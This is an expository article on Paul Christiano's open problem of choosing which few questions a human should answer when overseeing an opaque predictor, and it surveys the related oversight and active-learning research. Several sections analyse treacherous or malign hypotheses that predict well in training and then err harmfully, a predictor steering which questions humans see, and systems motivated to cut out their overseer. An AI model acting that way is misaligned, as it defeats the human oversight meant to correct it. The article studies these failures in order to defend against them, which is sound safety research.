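# Paul Christiano's "Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors" and the problem of overseeing AI with little human feedback

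## The oversight proposals that gave rise to the question

"Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors" is a short blog post by Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who was then at the University of California, Berkeley. It poses an open question about how to train an AI system to act as people would want when they can look at only a tiny share of its decisions. Suppose a program is good at predicting how a human would answer a question, but the human has time to actually answer very few. The problem is to choose which questions the human should answer. Christiano explains why the obvious approaches fall short and invites either a solution or a proof that none exists.

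*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the post's date as January 3, 2016. Christiano presented it as a question about "AI control", his term for what people now usually call AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their operators intend. Today "AI control" mostly refers to safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its operators. Taylor and colleagues also used "alignment" in place of Christiano's "control" when they cited his December 2015 post "Scalable AI control" for the point that alignment techniques have to keep working as systems become more intelligent, or the safe systems will fall far behind the efficient ones.

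### A human in the counterfactual loop

The question came out of a way of supervising machines that Christiano proposed in *Human in counterfactual loop*. It was a fourth option beyond the three that people usually have in mind when they discuss automated trading or autonomous weapons: the machine acts alone, does what a human tells it, or acts while a human watches and can override it.

Each time the system needs a human judgment, it flips a heavily biased coin. In Christiano's example, the coin comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 flips. The system sends a human the relevant context only if the coin comes up heads, and the human may give feedback long after the decision. Whatever the result, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction. The human's feedback therefore comes too late to affect the decision that prompted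 it, but it gives the predictor an actual judgment to predict and corrects the predictor when it is wrong.

This is easier than the word "counterfactual" suggests. As long as the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land, predicting what the human will say if the coin lands heads is an ordinary conditional prediction, of the kind any useful predictor has to be able to make.

This arrangement is attractive mostly because human time is expensive and human answers are slow. One person can oversee a great many machines, and can spend hours on a choice that a machine made in seconds, so the judgment the machine predicts is a considered one. Christiano even allowed for a "democracy-in-the-loop", since the machines don't have to wait for the vote.

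Human involvement is needed because nobody can write down everything that matters. For example, a trading program with a rule to buy whatever it expects to gain value overnight might buy assets that turn out to be frozen, or make deals that are illegal or unethical. A program that predicts human feedback can avoid such purchases without a list of exceptions, provided it can tell that the human would object.

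The coin's probability cannot drop to zero, though. An overseer who steps in very rarely will forget how to do the job, but this is a weak constraint because one person can rotate among thousands of machines. The more serious constraint is that the predictor needs data. A sophisticated predictor might need very little, because it can draw on other evidence about people. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need examples of dropped boxes to know that dropping them is bad. A weak predictor may need regular consultations, although many similar systems can pool what they learn.

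Christiano argued that if the predictor is strong, every failure of the system comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake the human would also have made. He conceded that this protection is incomplete, because all oversight depends on the system's cooperation, and a system with a motive to cut the human out would still have plenty of opportunities. Apart from this problem, the arrangement's safety depends mostly on the predictor, so the next question is what happens when the predictor is wrong.

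### What random sampling guarantees and what it misses

Christiano gave the reassuring half of the answer in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually build a machine learning system by collecting examples, having people label them with the right answers, training on them and deploying the result. Such systems commonly go wrong because the world changes after the training data are collected, or because the data contain a coincidence that the system treats as a rule. The standard remedies are to keep training during deployment and to make the training cases as similar as possible to the real ones.

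Counterfactual oversight applies both remedies in full. After the system acts on each live case, a coin flip decides whether a person will label it, and the system trains on these labels as it goes. Because this choice has not been made when the system acts, nothing about a case can reveal whether a human will check it. The system therefore cannot behave well on training cases and badly on the rest. If the system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and the coin is independent of everything the system could have observed, then on average 2% of the labelled decisions will be wrong too.

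Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need the extreme version of the scheme, in which they choose training cases with a cryptographic random number generator. He wanted a practical solution that was "essentially perfectly robust" so that he could reason about very powerful systems without worrying about sloppy sampling. He had previously thought that training with humans involved could give a sophisticated AI useful hints about correct behavior but could hardly serve as part of the definition of correct behavior. Thinking through the random-sampling scheme largely removed the narrow version of that worry.

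However, the guarantee covers only the average error rate, so a system can satisfy it while mishandling a rare type of situation every time. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, of which Christiano's coin sends about ten to a human. If a type of situation comes up once a day, the chance that a human sees it on any given day is one in 100,000, so the average wait for the first human answer is 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The system could mishandle that situation every day while its record on labelled cases contained no errors for longer than its operators live. The guarantee would still hold, because the error rate is one in a million among the labelled decisions as well as among all decisions, but ten labels a day are too few to reveal it.

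Christiano set out to close this gap. In a forum note introducing the post, *active learning for opaque predictors*, he distinguished two ways prediction errors could cause serious trouble. A system might keep making bad predictions about situations it rarely or never explores, because those predictions are rarely or never corrected. Or a handful of bad predictions might be enough for a catastrophe. He thought the persistent errors were the more important and fundamental problem. He set the catastrophic ones aside for later, with some hope that a good method for finding informative questions could eventually find the dangerous ones before they arose in practice. This order of work makes sense even for a reader who ranks the dangers the other way round, because it is hard to see how anyone could rule out the first mistake without some way of locating the cases where mistakes are likely. The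 ranking itself is open to dispute, since a method that learns quickly from mistakes helps little if a single mistake can be fatal.

Better prediction would not solve the problem. Even an ideal predictor makes errors, because past observations do not in general determine the next one. Christiano also worried about errors that are rare by design. In his admittedly exotic example, a powerful predictor might be unsure whether its observations come from the ordinary world or from a simulation. The two hypotheses could differ in only a few situations, and whoever controlled the simulation could choose those situations to cause harm. If the predictor gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, one real human answer in a situation where they differ is enough to eliminate the simulation hypothesis. The damage depends on how many decisions the system makes before somebody asks for that answer, and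 random sampling may take centuries to select such a situation.

### Approval, bootstrapping and ALBA

The post was part of a larger program of work on counterfactual oversight, supported by a $50,000 grant. The project summary is available on the Future of Life Institute's web page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). The grant is much older than the page, since Christiano already credits the institute's support in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index page last edited on February 2, 2016. In the summary, Christiano named two difficulties. For safety, the system must not do harm by predicting its operator incorrectly. For efficiency, the operator must be able to give meaningful oversight in areas too complex for an unaided person. Christiano's question about active learning concerns the first difficulty, but the proposals for dealing with the second made the question much more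 pressing.

The basic design was the approval-directed agent, which Christiano described in 2014. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, summarizes the design in two steps. The agent estimates the rating a human would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It has no other goal. If the human would disapprove of a plan to seize resources or disable the off switch, the plan gets a low rating and the agent does not choose it.

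Such an agent depends on its predictor even more than the trading program does, because it has to rate the actions it rejects as well as the one it takes. If it wrongly gives a good action a low rating, it will not take that action, so feedback on the actions it does take will never correct the rating. Rating an action too high is worse, because the agent picks the action with the highest rating and so tends to pick one that the predictor overestimates. Even a predictor that is accurate for nearly every action can lead the agent to choose a bad one if it greatly overrates that action.

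Approval is also only as good as the judgment behind it, and a human cannot sensibly rate a plan that is too complicated to follow. Christiano's "Approval-directed bootstrapping" proposes starting with a weak system that a human can oversee. The human then uses that system as an assistant while judging a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the assistant for the next round. If each step preserves the human's intentions, oversight can keep up with systems that no unaided human could evaluate. But if an assistant answers some rare sub-question badly, it can spoil the human's judgment of the larger question, and the next system then learns from the spoiled judgment.

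Later in 2016 Christiano assembled these pieces into an explicit proposal called ALBA, which alternates between two operations. The first trains an agent on an overseer's feedback. The second lets the overseer call on many copies of that agent, which makes the overseer slower but more capable, and its feedback can then train the next agent. Each judgment takes more work as the process continues, so limiting the number of judgments becomes more important. Christiano listed efficient active learning among the requirements that nobody had yet met. He also considered other ways to reduce the need for human feedback, including training a second model to predict human ratings, in *Efficient feedback*, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system sees its true reward in only a small share of its trials.

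### Active learning, log loss and regret

Most machine learning systems train on whatever examples they are given, but in active learning the learner, or a procedure that uses it, chooses which cases a human labels. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 1,023 cases are ordered along a line and the right answer switches from "no" to "yes" at some unknown point, which leaves 1,024 possible positions for the switch. A learner that always requests a label for the middle remaining case finds the exact position with 10 labels, while one that gets labels for random cases typically needs several hundred.

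Taylor and colleagues illustrate the idea with an old parable about a neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to measure brightness. An active learner, as they describe it, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. Here the set would include both the hypothesis that the two classes differ in tank design and the hypothesis that they differ in brightness. The learner then looks for a case where these hypotheses predict different labels, such as an American tank in sunshine, and asks a human about it. That single label rules out the brightness hypothesis, which a thousand more photographs of American tanks on cloudy days would not have done.

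Christiano's problem also needs a way to score predictions. Log loss is a penalty, in bits, equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The penalty is 1 bit if the predictor gave the true answer a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave 1/1,024. It is close to zero when the predictor is confident in the right answer (about 0.014 bits at a probability of 0.99), but it grows without limit as the predictor becomes more confident in a wrong one.

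Humans are not perfectly predictable, so some questions are hard for any predictor, and total loss is a poor measure of how well a predictor has learned. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the total loss of a chosen comparison predictor on the same data from the learner's total loss. If the learner has lost 60 bits and the comparison predictor 50, the regret is 10 bits.

Some learners have bounded regret. For example, a predictor might start with equal probability on 1,024 candidate models, one of which is good, and update by Bayes' rule as answers come in. It assigns any sequence of answers at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the good model does, so its total loss exceeds the good model's by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. In the simulation example, two candidates start at 50% each, so the bound is 1 bit. If each assigns probability 1 to its answer, the predictor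 loses that bit the first time a human answers a question on which the candidates disagree, and it matches the good candidate from then on.

A limit on regret would also limit harm if a human answered every question. But a predictor's loss is counted only when there is a true answer to score it against. A wrong prediction on an unlabelled case adds nothing to that loss and gives the predictor nothing to learn from, even if the system acts on the prediction and the result is bad. The predictor in the simulation example can lose only one more bit, but that could happen today or in 274 years, depending on who is asked which questions.

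In the tanks example, the right question was easy to find because both hypotheses were visible. Christiano's predictors are opaque, meaning a user can obtain their predictions but cannot list or compare the hypotheses behind them. Such a predictor may contain a disagreement that one well-chosen question would settle, but the user has no evident way to find that question.

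## The problem and its bounds

### One answer for 100,000 questions

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, hosted on the website Arbital, Christiano states the worry about unchecked errors as a quantitative problem. Each day a system answers 100,000 questions by predicting what a human would say, and a human has time to answer only one of them. A day goes badly if even one prediction is not acceptably good, and the aim is to choose the human's questions so that as few days as possible go badly. Christiano writes N for the number of daily questions and assumes, for simplicity, that they come from the same distribution every day.

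Christiano compares the predictor, which he calls Predict, with a second algorithm called GoodEnough, whose predictions are always acceptable. He assumes that if a predictor's expected log loss over a day is less than 1 bit above GoodEnough's, its predictions that day are acceptable too. He also assumes that over any sequence of data points, Predict's total log loss is at most R bits above GoodEnough's, where R is 10 in his example. The operators cannot consult GoodEnough and know only that such an algorithm exists.

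Christiano lets a solution assume that GoodEnough can foresee which questions Predict will answer poorly. It can also assume that GoodEnough can make predictions that span many days or go out of order, such as predicting what will happen today given what happens tomorrow. The operators may change how they use Predict, for instance by having it predict its own answers. They may also invent questions for the human instead of picking one from the day's list.

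The solution has to work even if Predict's errors are adversarial, coming at the worst possible times. A regret bound limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs. In *Handling adversarial errors*, a post last edited in February 2016, Christiano described two ways errors might really be adversarial. A search through many models might find one that performs well in training only because that is how it survives, and that behaves differently once it has other ways to survive. Or a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that it is in a simulation. He admitted that both cases were outlandish. His more ordinary reason for considering adversarial errors was that a scheme that fails under them probably has some other flaw, such as training data that never cover an important kind of case.

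Counting bad days is a suitable way to measure the persistent errors Christiano put first in his forum note, but not the catastrophic errors he set aside, because a day with one slightly poor answer counts the same as a day with a disaster.

### Choosing at random

If the operators pick a random question each day, Christiano puts the number of bad days at N·R, which is 1,000,000 days or about 2,700 years. He gives no derivation, but it is easy to reconstruct. By the first assumption, a day can go badly only if Predict's total expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit above GoodEnough's. A random question from such a day therefore has an expected excess of at least 1/100,000 of a bit. By the second assumption, the total excess on all the questions the human ever answers is at most 10 bits, so there can be at most 1,000,000 bad days on average.

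A predictor could be this slow to learn. Suppose it gives the right answer to one question a probability of only 1/2, while GoodEnough gives it a probability of 1, and whenever a human corrects this error, a similar one appears on another question. Each error adds 1 bit of regret when the human finds it, and finding it takes 100,000 days on average, so ten errors take a million days. *Handling adversarial errors* uses the same arithmetic with milder numbers. If a human reviews a random 1% of decisions, a single mistake in the learner's accounts leads to about 100 bad decisions, of which only one is corrected.

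The derivation has a gap, though, because it treats the 10 bits as a fixed budget. That is right only if Predict never does better than GoodEnough on other days. If GoodEnough knew the exact probabilities of the human's answers, no predictor could beat it on average and the budget would be fixed. But Christiano did not want to assume that GoodEnough predicts humans perfectly.

He showed how a predictor could exploit this in *Online guarantees and AI control*, another of his Arbital posts. Suppose Predict can foresee trivial details that look random to GoodEnough, the algorithm it is competing with. Each detail it predicts correctly earns it a "point", which can later offset a completely wrong prediction about something important, so with enough trivial details it could get every important question wrong. If loss is measured in bits, Predict can gain 1 bit on GoodEnough for each detail that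 GoodEnough treats as a coin flip. After 1,000 such details, Predict could give the right answer to each of 100 important questions a probability of just 1/1,024, and its total loss would still be no worse than that of a GoodEnough that answered all 100 perfectly.

Christiano considered this very unnatural behavior for a predictor. He suggested ruling it out by also comparing Predict with simple modifications of itself, such as a team that uses Predict for the trivia and ordinary human judgment for the important decisions. A predictor that wasted its points would do much worse than this team. He called the approach unsatisfying, but the bound of a million bad days does not follow without some such condition.

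### Why a thousand bad days may be unavoidable

Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. His formula for this number was min{2^R, N}, and his hard case was a set of equally likely models that each make one peculiar prediction.

The following reconstruction uses 1,024 models and the same 100,000 yes-or-no questions every day. Each model predicts "yes" to a different question and "no" to all the others. One model describes the human correctly. Predict averages over the models, so it gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024 on each of those 1,024 questions. This is nearly right for 1,023 of them and badly wrong for the one to which the human would say "yes".

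A query usually eliminates only one model. If the human says "no" to an exceptional question, the model that predicted "yes" is eliminated, and the other 1,023 are still equally likely. Choosing queries cleverly does not help, because nothing distinguishes the remaining exceptional questions until the human answers them. In the worst case, the operators have to eliminate 1,023 wrong models one by one and have a bad day for each.

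Predict's regret is still 10 bits. The first "no" adds log2(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits, to its loss, the second adds log2(1,023/1,022), and so on. After k "no" answers, the total is log2(1,024/(1,024 − k)). If the next answer is "yes", Predict gave it a probability of 1/(1,024 − k) and loses another log2(1,024 − k) bits. The two amounts add up to log2(1,024), or 10 bits, for any k. The second assumption therefore holds through as many as 1,023 bad days, because it limits the total loss and not the number of days over which Predict incurs it.

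The N in the formula matters when R is larger. With R = 20 there could be over a million models, but there would still be only 100,000 questions, and the human could answer all of them in 100,000 days.

Learning theorists know this kind of example well. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes n points on a line and n hypotheses, each of which marks a different point as positive. Finding the right hypothesis takes a number of queries proportional to n in the worst case. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced a measure of this difficulty called the star number. It is the size of the largest set of points for which some hypothesis has, for each point, a rival that disagrees with it at that point and nowhere else in the set. For the 1,024 models, the star number is 1,023.

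Letting a learner invent its own questions sometimes greatly reduces the number of labels it needs. Wang and Dughmi explain that if the hypotheses are straight lines that divide a plane into two classes, a learner restricted to a given pool of points needs a number of labels proportional to 1/error, while a learner that can ask about any point needs only about the logarithm of that number. But inventing questions does not help with the 1,024 models, or with intervals on a line, since a short interval can always lie between the points the learner has asked about. A real human might be able to say whether any of the first 512 exceptional questions deserves a "yes", which would halve the list of models, but the example rules this out by assuming that the models agree about everything except their own exceptions.

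Christiano said he would be very happy with a guarantee of 2^R bad days, or with any guarantee that did not depend on N. If R were 10 and the system answered a billion questions a day, random choice could lead to 10 billion bad days, while 2^R would be only 1,024. The 2^R guarantee is only attractive for small R. With 100,000 questions a day, it is better than random choice's bound of N·R up to R = 21, and worse from R = 22 onward. Writing about reinforcement learning agents in *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano expected the regret to be quite large before training but possibly very small once the agents had shown that they could act effectively. The exponential bound therefore makes most sense for a predictor that has already learned most of what it needs to know about people.

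### Visible and hidden hypotheses

Christiano notes in his Arbital post that the problem has a standard solution if Predict keeps an explicit distribution over hypotheses, at least 1/1,000 of which are competitive with GoodEnough. Each day the human answers the question on which the hypotheses disagree most, and at most 1,000 days go badly.

The reason is easiest to see if every question is yes-or-no and every hypothesis gives a definite answer, a simplification Christiano does not spell out. Suppose Predict gives the answer favored by the weighted majority of hypotheses. On a bad day, the majority is wrong about some question, and the adequate hypotheses, which have 1/1,000 of the original weight, are in the minority. Each side of that question therefore has at least 1/1,000 of the original weight. The human answers the day's most disputed question, which divides the hypotheses at least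 as evenly, so either answer eliminates at least 1/1,000 of the original weight. The adequate hypotheses are never eliminated, so there can be at most 999 bad days.

A share of 1/1,000 corresponds to a regret of about 10 bits, so this method roughly achieves the 2^R that Christiano suspected was the best possible. The forum reply *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* simplifies the case to n predictors, one of which is good. In Christiano's simulation example, where R is 1 bit, operators who can see both hypotheses can find a question on the first day that separates them. If they choose at random, the bound is 100,000 bad days.

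An opaque predictor does not let them do this. If it gives "yes" a probability of 50%, the operators cannot tell whether it has one hypothesis, which predicts that the human is undecided, or two confident hypotheses that contradict each other. A human answer would show which hypothesis is right in the second case but would be nearly useless in the first.

One alternative is to have Predict generate questions that it will answer poorly. If it succeeds, it learns a lot from the human's answers. If it fails even though such a question exists, it can learn from that error too, but progress may be exponentially slower. This is how Christiano accounts for the 2^R. For example, suppose GoodEnough would name the troublesome question with certainty. Predict's loss can be at most 10 bits higher, so it must give that question a probability of at least 1/1,024. Sampling questions from Predict would then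 produce the right one within about 1,024 tries on average, however large N is.

Predict cannot learn to find poor answers unless somebody can recognize them. High loss is not enough to identify them, because humans are partly random. Suppose one question asks a human to pick a random number from 1 to 1,024. Every good predictor, including GoodEnough, has a loss of about 10 bits on this question, and there is nothing to learn. On another question, Predict gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 and GoodEnough gives it nearly 1. Predict's loss is only 1 bit, but almost all of it was avoidable. Searching for high losses would keep selecting the first question. Searching for large gaps between Predict and GoodEnough would select the second, but that requires GoodEnough's predictions, and anyone who had those could use them instead of Predict's.

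Randomness in human labels makes learning harder even when the learner can see each hypothesis. As *Activized Learning* (2011) explains, a learner with noisy labels cannot eliminate a hypothesis after a single mistake, since even the best one may make mistakes. The learner can still compare how well each hypothesis does over many labels, but it cannot do this with an opaque predictor, which has no separate record for each hypothesis.

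Christiano knew of no existing work that addressed his problem directly. According to Hanneke and Yang, the theory of active learning began with the case where labels are noiseless and fit some classifier in a known class. Christiano wanted worst-case guarantees with almost no assumptions about the model. He hoped a very powerful learner's ability to predict its own behavior would make up for the lack of assumptions. He said a proof of impossibility would also be a great result.

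### Predictors that can predict themselves

Christiano suggested two idealized predictors to make this ability precise. One is Solomonoff induction, which averages over all hypotheses a computer program could express, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. With this predictor, GoodEnough could be a physical model of the human and their environment. But Solomonoff induction is not computable, so it cannot in general predict itself or a larger system that contains it.

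A reflective oracle machine is a program that can query an oracle about the probable outputs of other programs, including programs that use the same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the obvious paradoxes by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite, the oracle can avoid a contradiction by returning 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Nobody could build such a predictor, but Christiano thought that a method that worked for it might also work under more plausible assumptions, and would at least rule out a realistic proof that the problem is impossible.

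The reflective version of Solomonoff induction also offers a way to deal with the "points" problem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies rules that predict only some bits of a sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it". The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. The predictor's total loss can exceed the hybrid's by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description. Because the two make identical predictions where the rule doesn't apply, the predictor can't make up for errors on the bits the rule covers by predicting the other bits well.

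The same comparison would work in Christiano's example, though Kusum does not discuss it. The hybrid would use GoodEnough for the important questions and Predict for the trivia, so good predictions of trivia could no longer make up for bad answers to important questions. This is a rigorous form of the modification that Christiano found unsatisfying. Ordinary Solomonoff induction does not always have this property. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that it can fail to learn even the rule about repeated bits when an adversary chooses the other bits. Neither result helps with choosing questions, because Kusum's predictor sees every outcome before it makes its next prediction.

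### When the questions form a tree

Christiano was especially interested in a harder version of the problem in which answers depend on other answers. *Handling adversarial errors* contains a small example in which a system has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check its answer, the human asks the same question about the numbers from 1 to 4,000 and from 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the system if the three answers are consistent. The human then checks one of the halves the same way, and continues until the question is whether a single number is prime, which the human can check by hand.

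If the system is wrong about whether 1 is prime but consistent everywhere else, its final answer is wrong, and a random series of checks has a 7,999 in 8,000 chance of missing the error. Even if the system assigns equal probability to both possibilities, it will make 8,000 errors on average before it learns the answer, although one well-chosen question would have been enough to teach it.

The tree-structured problem in Christiano's Arbital post is much larger, with a separate question for every string of up to 100 bits, or about 2.5 × 10^30 questions a day. The system uses very few of them, but a day can go badly just because Predict would answer one of them badly if asked.

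In Christiano's example, a user wants to know how many 100-bit primes there are. To find out how many begin with "10", the human can ask Predict how many begin with "100" and how many begin with "101", then add the two answers. Suppose Predict greatly overestimates how many primes begin with "100100". If it can also predict that it will do this, its answer for "10010" will be too large, and so will its answers for "1001" and every shorter prefix, up to the total.

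Spot checks higher up the tree may not reveal the error. A human who works out the answer for "1001" with the system's help also gets an inflated number, so Predict's inflated answer looks correct. Only checking a question at or below the original error can expose it. If the operators choose at random among all the questions, the earlier bound of N·R becomes about 2.5 × 10^31 bad days, far longer than the age of the universe. The operators therefore need a guarantee that does not depend on N, which would be only a convenience in the original problem.

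Christiano considered the tree-structured version harder to state precisely and much harder to solve. He wrote that if it was impossible, his bootstrapping scheme would face a real challenge. The overseer in *Approval-directed bootstrapping* thinks for a long time before judging, and that deliberation can rest on many smaller answers that no human has checked. Without a solution, there may be no way to find the bad answers before the next agent learns from them.

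## Theoretical answers: asking when models disagree

When operators can see a predictor's hypotheses, they can have the human answer the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* points out that a malicious predictor in the mixture can use this to steer what the human reads. If it disagrees sharply with the others about some strange question, the operators will put that question to the human, possibly with bad results.

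The post's remedy is to use only questions that arise naturally. For each question, the system compares the answers of the predictors that have done well so far. If they agree, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, uses the human's answer and scores every predictor against it. A malicious predictor can't invent a question under this scheme, though it can still wait for a particular one to arise.

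The system may then have to stop and wait for a human at a bad moment. The post suggests forecasting which questions will come up and asking about the disputed ones early. The search for these questions should not look inside the predictors or sift through a huge number of possibilities, because a powerful search could find the kind of engineered question that the remedy is meant to keep away from people.

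### Learners that know what they know

The scheme is close to KWIK learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) named in *Knows What It Knows*. A KWIK learner faces a series of questions that an adversary may choose. It must either answer each one accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it learns the answer. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the learner can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

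If there are finitely many hypotheses and the answers contain no randomness, the learner can answer when all remaining hypotheses agree and ask when they don't. Each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the number of queries is at most one less than the number of hypotheses. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is also there. With 20 patrons, over a million groups could turn up, but there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner therefore needs at most 379 observations to predict every fight.

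For the 1,024 models in the earlier example, each with its own exceptional question, the limit is 1,023 queries. That equals the worst-case number of bad days in Christiano's problem, but a KWIK learner has no bad days because it asks before it answers. However, all the exceptional questions come up on the first day, so the learner may need all 1,023 human answers that day, and the human in Christiano's problem gives only one.

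Never making a mistake can also require a great many queries. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if certain features, out of 40 possible ones, are all present. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" when unsure and will be wrong at most 41 times, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^20 queries, or about a million. Randomness adds to the number of observations needed. Li and colleagues' method uses about 1,060 observations to estimate the probability of one yes-or-no answer to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

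*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a KWIK learner for any finite set of probabilistic models, which is close to the mixture-of-predictors problem. But as Arbital's *Reliable prediction* notes, it is hard to show that KWIK learning is possible for anything much richer than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors, and a model of a human is far richer than either.

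One way to ask less often is to tolerate some mistakes, as *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) proposed. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) worked out the best possible tradeoff for a case that resembles the "strange question" problem. Ordinary questions come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary mixes in others. Every mistake counts against the learner, but declining to answer counts only if the question was an ordinary one. If the adversary plans its questions in advance and the learner doesn't know the distribution, a learner for the simplest classes of hypotheses can keep both mistakes and needless refusals to roughly the square root of the number of questions, or about 1,000 of each in a million questions, ignoring constants. If the learner does know the distribution,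 it does much better. It makes only about two needless refusals on average, and its mistakes grow with the logarithm of the number of questions.

### Acting only as far as the models agree

People are partly random, so a learner that waits for its models to agree exactly may wait forever. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a human without requiring exact agreement. It keeps a set of candidate models of the human and updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever the human makes a choice. At each step it finds the lowest probability that any of the models with the most weight gives to each action. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and with the remaining probability it asks the human to choose.

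Suppose two models are plausible. One gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The system takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1, and queries the human the remaining 30% of the time. If the first model is correct, the human would take the second action 10% of the time. The system takes it 10% of the time by itself and another 3% through the human, or 13% in total.

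More generally, as long as the correct model is among those consulted, the system's probability of taking any given action is at most the human's probability multiplied by 1 plus the query probability. A malign hypothesis, meaning one that predicts well until a chosen moment and then errs harmfully, therefore can't make the system do anything the human would never do, because its disagreement with the correct model only leads to a query.

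Cohen and colleagues proved three things about this learner, all on the assumption that the true model of the human is one of the candidates:

- Let w be the true model's initial weight, and let α be the setting that determines how little weight a model can have and still be consulted. The true model is always among those consulted with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- If there are A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³. Queries therefore become rarer, although they may never stop.
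- If an event would be extremely unlikely with the human acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting, provided the true model stays among those consulted.

The second bound is very loose. If w is 1/1,000, α has to be about 1/100,000 to keep the true model under consideration with 99% probability. With two actions, the bound is then about 4.8 × 10^19, so the learner could query at every step for longer than anyone could run it without exceeding the bound. The learner made far fewer queries in a toy example, in which it recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. With 531,441 candidate models and 32,768 time steps, it averaged about 487 queries over 20 runs, and no client ever quit.

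The assumption about the true model is the more serious weakness. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They also had no general advice for setting α, which depends on a guess about w.

Taking the lowest probability matters because an average is easy to exploit. Suppose a wrong model with 1% of the weight assigns 100% probability to the human taking some harmful action. The average probability of that action is then at least 1%, while the minimum is zero if the true model assigns it zero probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that a related problem affects a standard safeguard, training a system to earn reward while penalizing it for departing from a model of trusted behavior. If that model is a Bayesian predictor,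 the penalty does not reliably control an advanced system. The paper suggested replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which is close to the rule the imitator follows.

### How many queries malign hypotheses can force

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the imitator as a theoretical solution to the inner alignment problem, the risk that training selects a model with aims of its own. Christiano replied with a hard case. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions that could each be catastrophic. On each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with the other 999. The dissenter is wrong on 999 of the decisions, but on the remaining one it is the correct hypothesis and all the others recommend a catastrophe. The learner can't identify that decision in advance, so it has to ask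 every time. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and for a model as complicated as a human, w is astronomically small.

Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that his own bound was even worse, but he thought the case was unrealistic. Most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations long before any catastrophe, so early data would eliminate them many at a time. The models left would be the ones able to predict well for as long as they chose. The important quantity is then the weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one.

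Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, turned this ratio into an algorithm. It assumes yes-or-no questions and hypotheses that give definite answers. Let ε be an upper limit on the total initial weight of all malign hypotheses and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with weight below δ. For each question, it adds up the weights of the hypotheses that give each answer. If one answer's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if all surviving hypotheses agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise, it asks the human.

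A lead of more than ε is enough because, as Cohen pointed out, the same answer would win if the malign hypotheses were removed. Kosoy assumed that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe and that asking the human never does harm.

The learner queries only when the two sides are nearly balanced, so while the total surviving weight is much larger than ε, each query eliminates about half of it. About log(1/ε) queries reduce it to about ε. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, and only about ε/δ hypotheses can be left. The total is O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ). With ε = 2^-10 and δ = 2^-20, this is about 10 + 1,024 = 1,034 queries, up to constant factors. A learner that required unanimity could need about a million, since that many hypotheses could each have a weight of 2^-20.

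Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. For partly random humans, he expected the number to grow as (ε/δ)², or about a million in this example. Cohen was slightly less confident that this extension would be easy, because ever smaller probabilities can still add up to infinity.

Christiano still had three doubts. He thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, which would make the bound useless. If it takes a trillion bits to describe a model, he argued, it would not be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter. He reasoned that a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to betray it, so the part that works out the truth should be simpler by itself. Christiano answered that a part is not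 always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a long program and then run it.

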